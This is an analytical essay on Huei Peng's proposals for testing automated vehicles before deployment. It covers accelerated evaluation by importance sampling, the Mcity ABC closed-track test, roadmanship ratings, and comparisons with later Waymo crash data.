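# Huei Peng's public views on validating automated vehicles before deployment

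## Who Huei Peng was and what he meant by proving a vehicle safe

Huei Peng (1962–2022) was a mechanical engineer at the University of Michigan who became known, late in his career, for his views on how to test driverless cars and what a developer should have to show before putting one on a public road. He took his doctorate at Berkeley in 1992, joined the Michigan faculty in 1993 and worked on vehicle control, the mathematics of how a machine should steer and brake in response to what it measures. Coursera's short biography, *Huei Peng*, also lists his interest in active safety systems, such as automatic braking, which act before a crash, and in models of human drivers, "with a special focus on understanding how they err." Both interests informed his later arguments. He directed Mcity, the university's partnership for automated vehicle research, from 2016 until the end of 2021. He died on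 November 17, 2022, and Mcity's *In Memory of Huei Peng* (2022) credits him with more than 300 technical publications.

Mcity is a partnership of the university, companies and government agencies that began in 2013. It runs a 16-acre test track, opened in 2015, with mock urban, suburban and rural roads. According to Mcity's *2021-2022 Progress Report*, members of the top tier, the Leadership Circle, pay $600,000 over three years, and affiliates pay $150,000. Members at the end of 2022 included General Motors, Subaru and Navya, which built the driverless shuttles that Mcity ran on campus. Peng described the test he proposed as independent, but some of the companies that might one day have to pass it were paying for the work, and researchers from Leadership Circle companies helped compile its driving scenarios. This doesn't invalidate his arguments, but the arrangement was less independent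 than the word suggests.

### Levels of automation and the operational design domain

SAE International, an association of engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels. The table summarizes the definitions that Vehicle Service Pros' *Vendor Newsmaker Q&A* (2019) printed alongside an interview with Peng and his team.

| Level | What the system does | What remains for the person |
|--|--|--|
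| 0 | Warns or briefly intervenes, at most | All the driving |
| 1 | Steers, or controls speed | Everything else |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Everything else, including watching the road |
| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Taking over on request |
| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions, even if nobody answers a request to take over | Nothing, within those conditions |
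| 5 | Does all the driving wherever and whenever a human could | Nothing |

Peng wrote mostly about Levels 4 and 5, which he grouped as highly automated vehicles, or HAVs. In an HAV, as Peng (2020) put it in *Conducting the Mcity ABC Test*, "you, the human, are a passenger." He was wary of the word "autonomous," which the press preferred. Michigan Business Network's *Automated Is Not Autonomous* (2018) took its title from the opening line of one of his keynotes.

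A vehicle's automation level specifies who is responsible for the driving. Engineers describe how much driving the vehicle can do by its operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it can drive itself. At Level 5 the ODD is, in Peng's phrase, "whenever, whatever and wherever human drivers can safely drive." At Level 4 it may be tiny. In *Mcity ABC Test*, Peng (2019) contrasted the promise of "anytime, anywhere, any weather, any speed, by anyone" with what was actually on the streets. Mcity's own shuttles ran at 12 mph, and May Mobility's vehicles in Detroit ran at 25. Operators chose the areas carefully, mapped them beforehand, stopped service in bad weather and kept a safety conductor on board. A shuttle that follows a fixed route by GPS is still Level 4 even if it never encounters a roundabout, a steep hill or an unprotected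 left turn (a turn across oncoming traffic with no signal to stop that traffic).

Peng thought the industry had caused much of the resulting confusion. Most developers kept strictly to their ODD, he wrote, but they did not explain it to reporters or the public, while some companies announced that Level 5 was two years away. In Metromode's *By creating safety best practices, Mcity builds public trust in AVs*, he drew an analogy with aviation: "But look at early planes. You couldn't fly high." On a panel hosted by Hitachi (2020), he said a company should tell its customers whether a Level 4 vehicle is limited by speed or weather, whether it stays inside a mapped boundary, and whether it can turn left when something partly blocks the view. The left turn is a matter of skill, which a map of the service area would not show.

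### What he thought could be proved

Some consumer surveys of the period listed, as a realistic choice, proof that an automated vehicle is "100 percent safe", and many respondents picked it first. Peng replied in 2019 that if people meant no crashes at all, nobody could meet the standard. Other drivers can run into a car that has done nothing wrong, so even a flawless automated vehicle would have some crashes on a road it shares with people, and a crash alone does not show that the software failed.

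Peng wanted a developer to state the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) and an outside tester to check that the vehicle copes with a wide sample of the encounters it will meet there, including other people's bad driving. In 2020 he narrowed this standard further by requiring every test case to be "foreseeable and preventable within the intended deployment bound." If a pedestrian leaps out too late for any car to stop or swerve, the test can't distinguish good software from bad, because both would hit him. With such cases excluded, Peng could be strict about the rest, and he wanted testers to grade safety pass or fail.

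Two years before the first of those papers, Zhao and Peng (2017), in *From the Lab to the Street*, had aimed for a different kind of proof, which was to show with 80 percent confidence that the vehicle is 90 percent safer than human drivers. That is a claim about how often bad things happen over all the driving a vehicle will ever do. Passing a set of track tests shows competence, but a tester can't work out a crash rate from it without also knowing how common each encounter is. Peng continued to use both ideas afterward, but neither of his later white papers says what crash rate on the road a given track score would correspond to.

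Peng also should have examined the word "preventable" more closely. He sorted cases by the conditions at the start of an encounter, so he took the vehicle's speed at that moment as given. His most demanding preventable case assumed that the vehicle reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 0.65 g (0.65 times the acceleration of gravity). A car would then need about 17 meters to stop from 30 mph and about 5 meters from 15 mph. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 10 meters ahead and the car has no room to swerve, the tester would discard the case as impossible at 30 mph but count it as a fair test at 15 mph. A vehicle could therefore escape blame for failing to slow down near the parked van. Peng's scenarios included driving with an obstructed view, which might catch some of these failures, but only if the tester also judges how fast the vehicle approached.

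Competence within the stated conditions of the ODD is also much less useful if the vehicle can't tell when fog or darkness has taken it outside them. Peng's full list of 50 scenarios included that ability, but Mcity's members left it out of the 35 they chose to fit the most important crash types and the physical limits of their track.

### Why the existing tests did not fit

Engineers test a conventional car's crashworthiness by putting dummies in it, crashing it into a wall and measuring the damage. A test of an automated vehicle has to measure how well the vehicle avoids crashes. Zhao and Peng thought this change was much bigger than it sounds, and compared the old tests to taking a patient's blood pressure and the new ones to giving an IQ test.

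Peng gave a more exact reason in 2019. A few crash tests are enough when injuries and structural damage always increase with speed, because a car that protects its occupants at 40 mph can then be trusted to protect them at 30. Software doesn't guarantee such a pattern, because an automated vehicle's response depends on how it combines readings from several sensors, how its perception software interprets them, and how heavily loaded its computer is at the time. The vehicle might brake well for a car that cuts in at one speed and badly at a slightly lower one. Outside testers can't search the code for weak spots because manufacturers keep it secret, so they can only observe what the vehicle does.

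Zhao and Peng reviewed four methods that engineers already used. The most obvious is the naturalistic field operational test, in which instrumented vehicles drive on real roads. The results are realistic but very slow to arrive. By the 2017 paper's estimate, an average driver would have to drive for 38 years to have one significant crash, and a project would cost at least $10 million before its results were statistically meaningful.

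A test matrix, which is a fixed list of scenarios, is quicker. For automatic emergency braking it has three: a stopped car ahead, a slower car holding its speed, and a car that brakes. Zhao and Peng objected that testers settle everything in advance and rely largely on data from human drivers. Peng added a probably stronger objection in his own 2019 paper. A company that knows the exact speeds and distances can tune its system to pass, so passing is very weak evidence of how the system performs at other speeds and distances. Three scenarios might be enough for a braking aid when a person is still in charge of the car, but Peng considered them far too few for a car with nobody at the wheel.

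Worst-case testing is a search for the most dangerous situation the vehicle could face. Peng wrote a paper on this method with W. Ma in 1999, and he still thought it useful to a company looking for flaws in its own design. But finding a worst case doesn't show how likely it is, so a regulator can't use it to predict how the vehicle will perform in ordinary use, and an insurer can't use it to set a premium. Different vehicles also have different worst cases, which makes the method a poor basis for a government standard that must treat all vehicles alike.

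That leaves Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws encounters at random, about as often as they occur in real driving, and runs the vehicle through each one. If the model of traffic is right, the share of runs that end in a crash is an estimate of everyday risk. The drawback is that crashes are rare in everyday driving. If one encounter in a million ends in a crash, a million runs will produce about one crash, which is too few to estimate the risk reliably.

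Field tests and plain simulation can estimate real risk but take too long. Test matrices and worst-case tests are fast but don't measure how often trouble occurs. Peng wanted both speed and probabilities, so he used accelerated evaluation, which makes risky encounters more frequent and then corrects the result mathematically. He still saw a use for worst cases, and the track test he proposed in 2019 included deliberately extreme situations as one part.

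### Naturalistic driving data

That kind of correction only works if the tester knows how often each encounter happens. Peng took these frequencies from naturalistic driving data, which are recordings of people driving on ordinary roads. Michigan had a great deal of this data. In the Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety Systems program, 108 volunteers drove 16 equipped cars a total of 213,309 miles. The Safety Pilot Model Deployment recorded more than 2,800 vehicles over 25 million miles between August 2012 and June 2014. An analyst can search such records for every time one driver cut in front of another, note the gap and the difference in speed, and fit a probability distribution. In 2020, Peng estimated that modeling a single scenario accurately takes data from thousands of events.

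He also used the recordings to measure normal driving. He cited a 2005 paper he published with K. Lee, which analyzed 107 drivers over more than 110,000 miles. When those drivers slowed down, they braked at less than 0.23 g on 99 percent of occasions and at less than 0.65 g on 99.99 percent. An automated vehicle that often brakes harder than people do, for no apparent reason, may surprise the driver behind it.

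These numbers may not apply elsewhere, because both programs recorded drivers in southeast Michigan. Peng warned that road users behave differently between countries and even between regions, and he wanted testers to use local data where it existed. But local recordings of this kind would still only show how people treat other human drivers. Peng raised the possibility that some people change their behavior around automated vehicles, even bullying them, and a database from 2014 can't show how often they would.

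### The public record

Most of what Peng said about testing is in three white papers. He wrote the 2017 paper with Ding Zhao, whose 2016 doctoral thesis was on accelerated evaluation, so the paper's claims belong to both of them. He is the only named author of the 2019 and 2020 papers, but he wrote them as Mcity's director and often presents an opinion as what "Mcity researchers" believe.

He also wrote two articles for wider audiences. *Saving lives by letting cars talk to each other* appeared in The Conversation in 2016, after a Tesla driver died while using the company's Autopilot system. Peng proposed wireless communication between vehicles as the remedy and said almost nothing about validating the vehicles. *Why and How Automated Vehicles Can Drive Like People*, published in the trade magazine #talkITS in the fall of 2019, argued that an automated vehicle should be predictable to the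 people around it as well as safe.

Some of Peng's statements are available only through other organizations. Mcity quoted him in a January 2019 press release, and Michigan Engineering's *First demonstration of Mcity's test concept for highly automated vehicles* (2021) also quoted him. Both statements are brief and promotional. The 2020 panel gives his answers at more length, in the first person. Its host, Hitachi, was a paying member of Mcity and labeled the piece as sponsored.

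The interview in Vehicle Service Pros needs more care because the magazine credits the answers to "the professor and his team." One answer describes "Uber's fleet of driverless taxis" as already on the road. Five months earlier, under his own name, Peng had called the Uber car a prototype and said it had a safety operator inside. Where the interview and the white paper differ, the white paper is the better guide to what he thought.

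Reporters' summaries are even weaker evidence of Peng's views. Michigan Business Network paraphrased nearly all of his 2018 keynote, and Michigan Public's *Future cars will communicate with each other making self driving vehicles safer* (2016) mixes quotation with summary. Metromode's reporter wrote that Peng was content to have no government mandate for safety testing and wanted the matter left to research and development, but did not quote him saying so. In the January 2019 white paper, Peng had called it "an excellent idea" for federal officials to require a minimum safety test before vehicles joined a pilot program on public roads.

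## Why road miles fall short and what simulation adds

In their 2017 white paper, Zhao and Peng estimated that test cars would have to drive 11 billion miles to meet their standard of proof, which was 80 percent confidence that the vehicle is 90 percent safer than human drivers. American drivers have a police-reported crash about once in 530,000 miles and a fatal one about once in 100 million. Zhao and Peng estimated that a useful incident of any kind occurs only about once in 100,000 miles. A test driver in city traffic covers at most 200 miles in an eight-hour shift, so each useful incident would take about 500 shifts. In Mcity's announcement of the paper, *New way to test self-driving cars could cut 99.9% of validation costs* (2017), Peng said that even the largest test programs of the day "fall woefully short of what is needed."

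The conclusion is right about deaths, but two of the numbers are wrong. The smaller error is a slip in the white paper, which states that one car driven 600 miles a day, over three shifts, would reach 100 million miles in a little over nine years. The car would reach 2 million miles in that time, the figure the announcement gives, and would need more than 450 years to reach 100 million.

### Where the 11 billion comes from

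Zhao and Peng did not derive the 11 billion or give a source for it. It matches a figure that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had published a year earlier for a different test. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, supposed a fleet whose death rate was 20 percent below the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. They asked how far it would have to drive to show the difference with 95 percent confidence and 80 percent power, where power is the chance that a trial detects an improvement that really exists. With H for the human rate and λ for the fleet's, their formula is

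miles = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (H − λ))²

and the answer is 11.3 billion. The distance is so long because a 20 percent difference is small compared with the random variation in a handful of deaths.

The condition that Zhao and Peng stated is easier to meet. A vehicle exactly 90 percent safer than people would have 0.109 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 80 percent confidence that a fleet does at least that well, a tester must drive it without a death for so many miles that a fleet with exactly that death rate would have only a 20 percent chance of doing the same. The distance is about 1.5 billion miles by Kalra and Paddock's formula for driving without failures. This is a minimum, since one death during the test would raise it to about 2.7 billion. Even 1.5 billion miles is far out of reach for a company that hasn't launched yet. RAND's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars, driving day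 and night at 25 mph, would need 67 years to cover that distance.

Zhao and Peng also never said whether the vehicle should be 90 percent safer as measured by deaths, injuries or crashes. The need for billions of miles depends on counting deaths. If they meant police-reported crashes, the same calculation gives about 8.5 million miles, which a large company could drive. Kalra and Paddock found a similar gap, with a 20 percent improvement taking 11 billion miles to show for deaths, 161 million for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes.

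### Difficult miles

In 2019, Peng added that miles in some cities test a vehicle more than miles in others, a problem separate from sample size. He cited a General Motors safety report in which the per-mile frequency of situations such as left turns and lanes blocked by construction differed by as much as a factor of 40 between San Francisco and Phoenix. A company that tests in the easier city will build up miles faster and need fewer interventions from its safety operators, but its engineers will learn less. He thought mileage and intervention counts were "fine" as measures but easy for companies to manipulate. For example, a company can lower its intervention count by telling operators to wait longer before taking over.

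Later data support the direction of his claim, but the difference in danger is much smaller than a factor of 40. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, publishes estimates of how often human drivers crash in the areas it serves. Its benchmark for crashes with an injury is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco, about 3.4 times the 1.95 in Phoenix. Crash rates also vary within a city. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, describe one driverless service in San Francisco that first tested in areas with a lower crash rate than the county as a whole. After its commercial launch, the mix of streets it drove had a human crash rate more than 30 percent above the county's, so its miles before and after the launch aren't directly comparable.

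### How accelerated evaluation works

Zhao and Peng compared their alternative, accelerated evaluation, to corrosion testing. Carmakers drive a car through salt and mud, then use a known rate of corrosion to work out how it would age, instead of leaving it outside for ten years to see whether it rusts. Accelerated evaluation does the same with dangerous traffic, in six steps. The cut-in, where another driver moves into the lane just ahead, illustrates each step.

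1. Collect recordings of ordinary driving. For cut-ins these came from 98 sedans in the Safety Pilot program that carried forward-facing cameras.
2. Keep only the events that matter. The researchers found 403,581 lane changes and kept the 174,000 or so in which the gap was closing.
3. Describe the human driver's behavior as random variables. Here they are the other car's speed, the gap it leaves, and the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is shrinking.
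4. Change the probabilities so that small gaps and short times to collision come up much more often.
5. Run the automated vehicle through a large number of encounters drawn from the changed probabilities.
6. Correct the results mathematically to recover the crash rate in everyday driving.

The last step uses importance sampling. Suppose f(x) is how likely an encounter x is on the road, and g(x) is how likely the tester has made it. Each crash then counts as f(x) ÷ g(x) of a crash instead of one. If the tester made an encounter 1,000 times more common than it really is, a crash in it counts as a thousandth. Over n encounters the estimate is

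crash probability ≈ (1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × f(xᵢ) ÷ g(xᵢ)

where I(xᵢ) is 1 if encounter i ended in a crash and 0 if it did not. On average this gives the same answer as sampling from real traffic, provided that g never rules out an encounter that could cause a crash.

A simple case shows how much work it saves. Suppose the danger of an encounter, X, follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so higher values are rarer, and the vehicle crashes whenever X exceeds 13.8. The chance of a crash is then one in a million. To estimate it within 20 percent at 80 percent confidence, a tester sampling from real traffic needs about 41 million draws, nearly all of them uneventful. If the tester instead draws from an exponential distribution with mean 13.8, about 37 percent of draws end in a crash. To correct for this, a crash right at the threshold counts as about 1/27,000 of a crash, and one at X = 20,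 which is much rarer in real traffic, counts as about one eight-millionth. About 760 draws then give the same precision.

Skewing the draws too far toward danger makes the test less efficient. If the tester raised the mean to 1,000, the test would take about 21,000 draws, because most of the crashes would be so extreme that they would carry almost no weight in the estimate. The researchers therefore had to search for a good g. In the lane-change work, they ran a few hundred simulated cut-ins, shifted the probabilities toward the ones that had caused trouble, and repeated the process.

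### The two studies

The savings that Zhao and Peng claimed come from two studies with colleagues. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2016) examines the hazard posed by a human driver ahead who speeds up and slows down. The team modeled that driver from 163,332 events recorded in 1.3 million miles of data. The simulated automated vehicle was a very simple controller that tried to stay two seconds behind the car in front.

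Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, simulated a car with adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking. They based the braking on tests of a 2011 Volvo V60 and warned that their version might not represent the real system well.

Both teams estimated how often the vehicle would crash, how often someone inside would be at least moderately injured (calculated from impact speed), and how often the vehicle would have a conflict, meaning it came too close to the other car. They ran each simulation until the estimate was within 20 percent at 80 percent confidence.

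| Scenario and event | Ordinary sampling | Accelerated | Saving |
|--|--|--|--|
| Car following, crash | 430 million runs | 3,840 runs | 112,000 times |
| Car following, injury | 420 million runs | 3,100 runs | 135,000 times |
| Car following, conflict | 1.07 million runs | 3,260 runs | 328 times |
| Lane change, crash | 47.1 million miles | 4,020 miles | 11,700 times |
| Lane change, injury | 47.0 million miles | 2,530 miles | 18,600 times |
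| Lane change, conflict | 45,300 miles | 16.4 miles | 2,770 times |

The white paper's range of 300 to 100,000 is therefore the car-following result. The low end applies to conflicts and the high end to crashes, because the method saves most when the event is rarest. Importance sampling accounts for only part of the lane-change figures. For conflicts, it cut the number of simulated lane changes from 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16. The rest of the factor of 2,770 came from leaving out the driving between lane changes, since the recorded cars met a closing lane change only once in 7.6 miles.

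The car-following study also produced a kind of crash that the researchers had not scripted. The lead car sped up, the automated vehicle accelerated to catch up, and the lead car then braked hard just as the automated vehicle overshot. Zhao and colleagues noted that the European and international test standards of the time included no similar scenario. Random driving was also an inefficient way to find it. When they gave the lead car uniformly random accelerations for comparison, its moves mostly cancelled out, and a million runs were not enough to produce a usable crash rate. This is good evidence that the method can help engineers find weaknesses, even if one doubts the crash rates it produces.

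### What the saving is worth

Zhao and Peng wrote that 1,000 accelerated miles would be equivalent to between 300,000 and 100 million ordinary ones. At those rates, matching their 11 billion ordinary miles would take between 110,000 and about 37 million accelerated miles. Matching the 1.5 billion that their stated condition requires would take between about 15,000 and 5 million. The lower figures are practical, but the rates hold only for one type of event, one scenario and one simulated vehicle, so they don't apply to driving in general.

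The harder problem is that the result depends on the model of human drivers, especially on its rarest values, where there is the least data. Zhao and colleagues found that an exponential and a Pareto distribution fit the recorded times to collision almost equally well, and chose the exponential "for simplicity." The choice hardly matters in the middle of the range, but it can matter a great deal at the dangerous end, because a Pareto distribution makes extreme values much more common. In the example above, if the true mean of X were 1.1 instead of 1, the crash probability would be 3.5 in a million, so a 10 percent error in the model would make the estimate wrong by a factor of three and a half. More simulation would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

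The simulated vehicles were idealized too. Neither had to recognize a pedestrian or see through fog, and the braking model assumed deceleration of about 1 g on a road with good grip. The studies tested how well a controller handles other people's driving but left out perception errors. Zhao and Peng acknowledged much of this, listing snow, fog, hand gestures, jaywalkers and drivers running red lights as things still to be modeled. They also planned to add left turns, street crossings and oncoming cars.

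A total crash rate adds up the risk from every type of encounter, so an estimate based only on the first two scenarios, car following and lane changes, would count every other type as zero. In Waymo's breakdown of the injury crashes that human drivers would have had in its service areas, the types closest to those scenarios, front-to-rear and sideways collisions, make up about a quarter. Collisions between vehicles at intersections make up about 40 percent. In both studies the automated car was the one behind, so neither measured the risk of another driver running into it.

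Newer simulators address this problem by modeling whole streams of traffic. *TeraSim* (2025) reports a test of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving program, in about 6,000 simulated episodes. The estimated rate was 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 2,000 times that of an average human driver. The researchers did not have to choose a scenario in advance, which is an advance on the 2016 studies. But they gave the software perfect information about its surroundings, so this test left out perception as well. The software also crashed about once every 240 miles, often enough that a test driver would find out in about a day. The result is therefore little evidence of whether such a simulator can measure the crash rate of a vehicle that crashes once in several million miles, which was the case Peng cared about.

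### What Waymo's miles show

When Zhao and Peng wrote, nobody had nearly enough driverless miles to compare with human drivers. Waymo now has enough. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. By Waymo's own analysis, they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for people driving in the same areas, or 82 percent fewer. They also had 95 percent fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, about 3 compared with the 58 expected at the human benchmark rate.

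Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, and the company raised the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 percent. The estimate has also been stable as the miles have grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes an earlier Waymo comparison, at 7.1 million miles, that found an 80 percent reduction.

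The best outside check is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group. Its researchers reviewed crash reports for about 50 million driverless miles and removed incidents that a person would probably not have reported to the police. They found 81 percent fewer injury crashes than for human drivers and 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes overall. The difference in police-reportable crashes varied by city, from 76 percent fewer in Phoenix to 35 percent fewer in San Francisco and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. Deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report takes judgment, but the injury result agrees closely with Waymo's.

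So road miles can show that a driverless fleet injures fewer people than human drivers do, with far less driving than 11 billion miles. But Waymo has not yet driven far enough for a precise comparison of deaths. At the 2024 national rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three over the same distance. Quartz (2026) put Waymo's total at more than 220 million miles in March, so the fleet was adding roughly 50 million a quarter. At that pace, it would take about six more years to reach 1.5 billion miles and more than 50 to reach 11 billion.

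All of those miles came after Waymo had put driverless cars on the road, and Peng wanted evidence before that step. Test miles with an operator on board can't fully replace them, because the operator prevents crashes that the tester would need to count. Scanlon and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, accept that a company launching a new system has no road record and must rely on tests. Software updates raise a smaller version of the same problem. As Kalra and Paddock pointed out, it takes many millions of miles to confirm that a change has made a vehicle safer, and by then the company may have changed the software again.

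Even after deployment, the public can calculate a company's crash rate only if the company publishes its mileage. Federal rules require developers to report crashes but not miles driven. IIHS had crash reports from Cruise, Zoox and Waymo, but could calculate a rate only for Waymo because the others had not released their mileage.

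## The closed-track test he proposed

Peng wanted developers to show basic competence in a weeks-long test on a closed track before they put a vehicle on a public road. He published the idea in January 2019 as the Mcity ABC Test, named after its three parts: accelerated evaluation, behavior competence and corner cases. His April 2020 white paper added a way to choose the test cases and score the results.

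### The three parts

Accelerated evaluation covers car following, lane changes and left turns. Peng picked these because they account for seven of the top ten types of crash between vehicles on a federal list. On the track, a second vehicle carries out the risky behavior in cases that the tester draws by importance sampling.

The track version can expose a vehicle to a lot of danger quickly, but it is unlikely to produce a crash rate as the simulations did. The 2016 car-following study needed 3,840 simulated runs to estimate one crash rate. At five minutes a run, a crew working eight hours a day would need 40 days to test that one maneuver as many times on a track.

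For behavior competence, Mcity's researchers and member companies reviewed lists from Waymo, other developers and Chinese authorities, and compiled a library of 50 scenarios. Half test the vehicle by itself, for example on a road with faded lane markings. Eighteen involve other vehicles, and seven involve pedestrians, animals and other road users. The 15 scenarios that members cut to reach the 35 for the Mcity track include several important ones, such as responding to motorcyclists, obeying a police officer who is directing traffic, and stopping as safely as possible when the vehicle can't leave its lane.

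Peng thought low-speed shuttles that follow a GPS path needed only 16 of the 35. The shorter list includes golf carts but has no separate item for traffic signals and stop signs, emergency vehicles or school buses. A shuttle on public streets may encounter all of these, and even at 12 mph it would need to make way for an ambulance. But Peng expected the library to grow, and he wanted testers to choose from it based on where each vehicle would operate.

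Corner cases are fixed tests at the edge of the operational design domain (ODD). Peng's example was a vehicle at its top speed, with the most obstructed view, meeting a pedestrian running at full speed. He also wanted cases aimed at known weaknesses, such as a black car on a dark night for a vehicle that relies on cameras. But few companies disclose their weaknesses. The only published list he knew of was Waymo's, and the test equipment of the time could not reproduce some of its cases, such as joggers zigzagging across the street. A case aimed at one vehicle's weakness also isn't equally hard for other vehicles, and Peng himself objected to worst-case testing as a government standard for that reason. He did not explain how a common score could include such cases.

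### Why he left out simulation

Peng had spent years developing simulation methods, but his independent test used none. He gave two practical reasons in 2019. Developers use different simulation packages that often don't work together, which makes it hard for an outside tester to run them all in the same way. Companies also guard the software as valuable intellectual property. A track test avoids both problems because the tester only needs the finished vehicle.

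Peng excluded simulation from the independent check but still saw a place for it in development. He described the industry's usual mix of simulation, track tests and road tests, and placed the ABC Test before further driving on public roads. He also accepted that only a limited number of tests could be run on a track and that vehicles would eventually have to be proven in traffic.

The compatibility problem may be getting easier to solve. In November 2026, the International Organization for Standardization published a standard that gives developers, testers and regulators a common way to show that virtual test results are trustworthy, according to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*. Such a standard can help a regulator judge a company's simulator, but it doesn't require the company to let outsiders use it.

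### Random cases of equal difficulty

To stop companies from tuning their vehicles to a known test, Peng wanted to publish the scenarios but draw the test cases at random and keep them secret. One vehicle might then draw easier cases than another, so he proposed giving every vehicle the same number of cases at each level of difficulty, like an exam in which students get different questions worth the same marks. His 2019 example was a set of 30 cut-ins, some worth five points and some worth four.

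In the 2020 white paper, the tester sorts the cases by working out whether a vehicle could avoid a crash with a given reaction time and braking rate. The braking rates of 0.23 g and 0.65 g come from his 2005 study of 107 drivers, as does a middle value of 0.41 g. Those drivers stayed below 0.41 g 99.9 percent of the times they slowed down.

Take a pedestrian who steps out ahead of a car at 25 mph, or 11.2 meters per second, and stays in its path. The car needs a distance of

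v × t + v² ÷ (2a)

to stop, where v is its speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration.

| Boundary | Reaction time | Braking | Distance before braking | Distance while braking | Total |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| Impossible / hard | 0.2 s | 0.65 g | 2.2 m | 9.8 m | 12 m |
| Hard / moderate | 0.4 s | 0.41 g | 4.5 m | 15.5 m | 20 m |
| Moderate / easy | 0.6 s | 0.23 g | 6.7 m | 27.7 m | 34 m |

The tester discards the case as impossible if the pedestrian steps out 10 meters ahead of the car. The case is hard at 15 meters, moderate at 25 and easy at 40. The tester also leaves out trivial cases, in which the pedestrian will clear the lane before the car arrives.

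The hard cases would be very difficult for a human driver. Peng put the average human reaction time at about 1.3 seconds, in which the car would travel 14.5 meters. An average driver would therefore hit a pedestrian 13 meters ahead before touching the brake. Peng justified this difficulty by arguing that careful people anticipate trouble, which makes up for their slow reactions. He called his reaction times "ball-park numbers" that testers might adjust for each scenario.

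Three levels of difficulty may be too few for a fair comparison. A pedestrian at 12.5 meters and one at 19.5 meters both count as hard cases, although the second gives the vehicle over 50% more distance. If each vehicle gets only ten hard cases, some vehicles will get easier ones than others. Peng noted that testers could use finer levels.

The method also depends on precise timing, because a challenge car that arrives half a second late can make a hard case easy. Peng's team fitted both cars with high-precision satellite positioning and had them exchange positions by radio. For pedestrians, they used a dummy on a low moving platform.

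### Safety and roadmanship

In 2019, Peng suggested a score based on the number of cases passed. By 2020 he wanted a pass or fail for safety, in which a vehicle would fail if it came closer to another road user than an agreed limit in distance or time. This is the better rule, since a points total would let a vehicle make up for hitting a pedestrian by doing well at lane changes.

He proposed a separate rating of up to five stars for roadmanship. The term comes from a 2018 RAND report and means driving that creates no hazards and responds well to those created by others. Peng added that the driving should look normal to other drivers. In a 2019 magazine article, he called a car that is safe but passes up many safe gaps "unacceptable." It holds up traffic, and the drivers stuck behind it may do something dangerous. A car that brakes hard for no visible reason may be hit from behind, so he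 wanted to penalize unexplained braking above 0.41 g. He would mostly ignore roadmanship and grade on safety when pedestrians and cyclists were involved.

Peng supported this argument with crash reports. *Automated Vehicles and Roadmanship* (Peng, Zhu and Lenneman, 2022) counted 105 crashes in 2.85 million miles of testing in California in 2019, or one in about 27,000 miles. It put the rate for human drivers at one police-reported crash in 500,000 miles. In most of the 105 crashes, a human driver had run into the back or side of the automated vehicle, and the paper suggested that some of the automated vehicles had been too cautious. The two rates aren't comparable, because the California reports included many minor crashes that people often don't report to the police. In 2020, Peng had named under-reporting as one possible explanation for the difference, along with bullying by human drivers.

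Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) later found in *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the IIHS findings on Waymo, that other drivers rear-ended driverless Waymos 40 percent less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars. This doesn't support the idea that automated vehicles in general are hit from behind more often. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes of all types was 68 percent lower than human drivers', so being rear-ended still makes up nearly twice as large a share of its crashes as of theirs. A car that seldom causes crashes will mostly appear in crash reports because somebody else hit it. The high share of rear-end crashes that Peng noticed is therefore weak evidence that the cars are too cautious, though a timid car can still be a nuisance and sometimes a hazard.

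### Time gaps and distance gaps

Peng used the unprotected left turn to show how a tester might award the stars. He measured the time gap, which is the number of seconds the oncoming car would take to reach the point where the two paths cross. In 2,000 left turns at a single intersection, every driver refused gaps shorter than 3 seconds and accepted gaps longer than 7.5 seconds. Between those limits, the share who turned rose gradually. A car that refuses a 9-second gap or accepts a 2.5-second gap is therefore outside the range of human behavior in that sample, too cautious in the first case and not cautious enough in the second. Peng offered the cut-offs for his star ratings only as examples.

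The 2022 paper, a joint study by Mcity and Toyota, casts doubt on time as the measure. Peng and colleagues used a public traffic camera in Jackson, Wyoming, to record more than 5,000 gaps that drivers took or refused. Distance alone correctly predicted 89.8 percent of the decisions, and the time gap alone predicted 83.3 percent. Neither snow nor the length of the wait made a noticeable difference. At roundabouts, where they had more than 22,000 observations of their own and two public datasets, time predicted decisions as well as distance did. Toyota was a paying member of Mcity's Leadership Circle, but the finding doesn't obviously favor the company. Mcity's publicity article, *Designing AVs to be safe, courteous starts with understanding how people think* (2022), overstated the roundabout result by calling time the more important factor.

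The researchers explain this by saying that people judge a car's speed poorly when it comes straight toward them and better when it crosses their field of view. If so, a rating based on time gaps at one intersection may not work on a faster road. A five-second gap is 56 meters at 25 mph and about 100 meters at 45 mph, and drivers who judge gaps by distance would treat those two very differently.

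Basing the rating on distance could be worse. A driver who accepts a 60-meter gap has 5.4 seconds to turn when the oncoming car is doing 25 mph, but only 3 seconds at 45 mph. If people do this because they misjudge speed, there is no reason to make a vehicle with radar copy them. The 2022 paper nevertheless describes the aim as behavior "statistically undistinguishable" from human driving. It would make more sense to use distance to predict what other drivers expect, and to keep a minimum time gap for safety. The team acknowledges that the finding may not be general, because it comes from one intersection. They also had to estimate speeds from camera images, and errors in those estimates would have made the time gap look less useful than it is.

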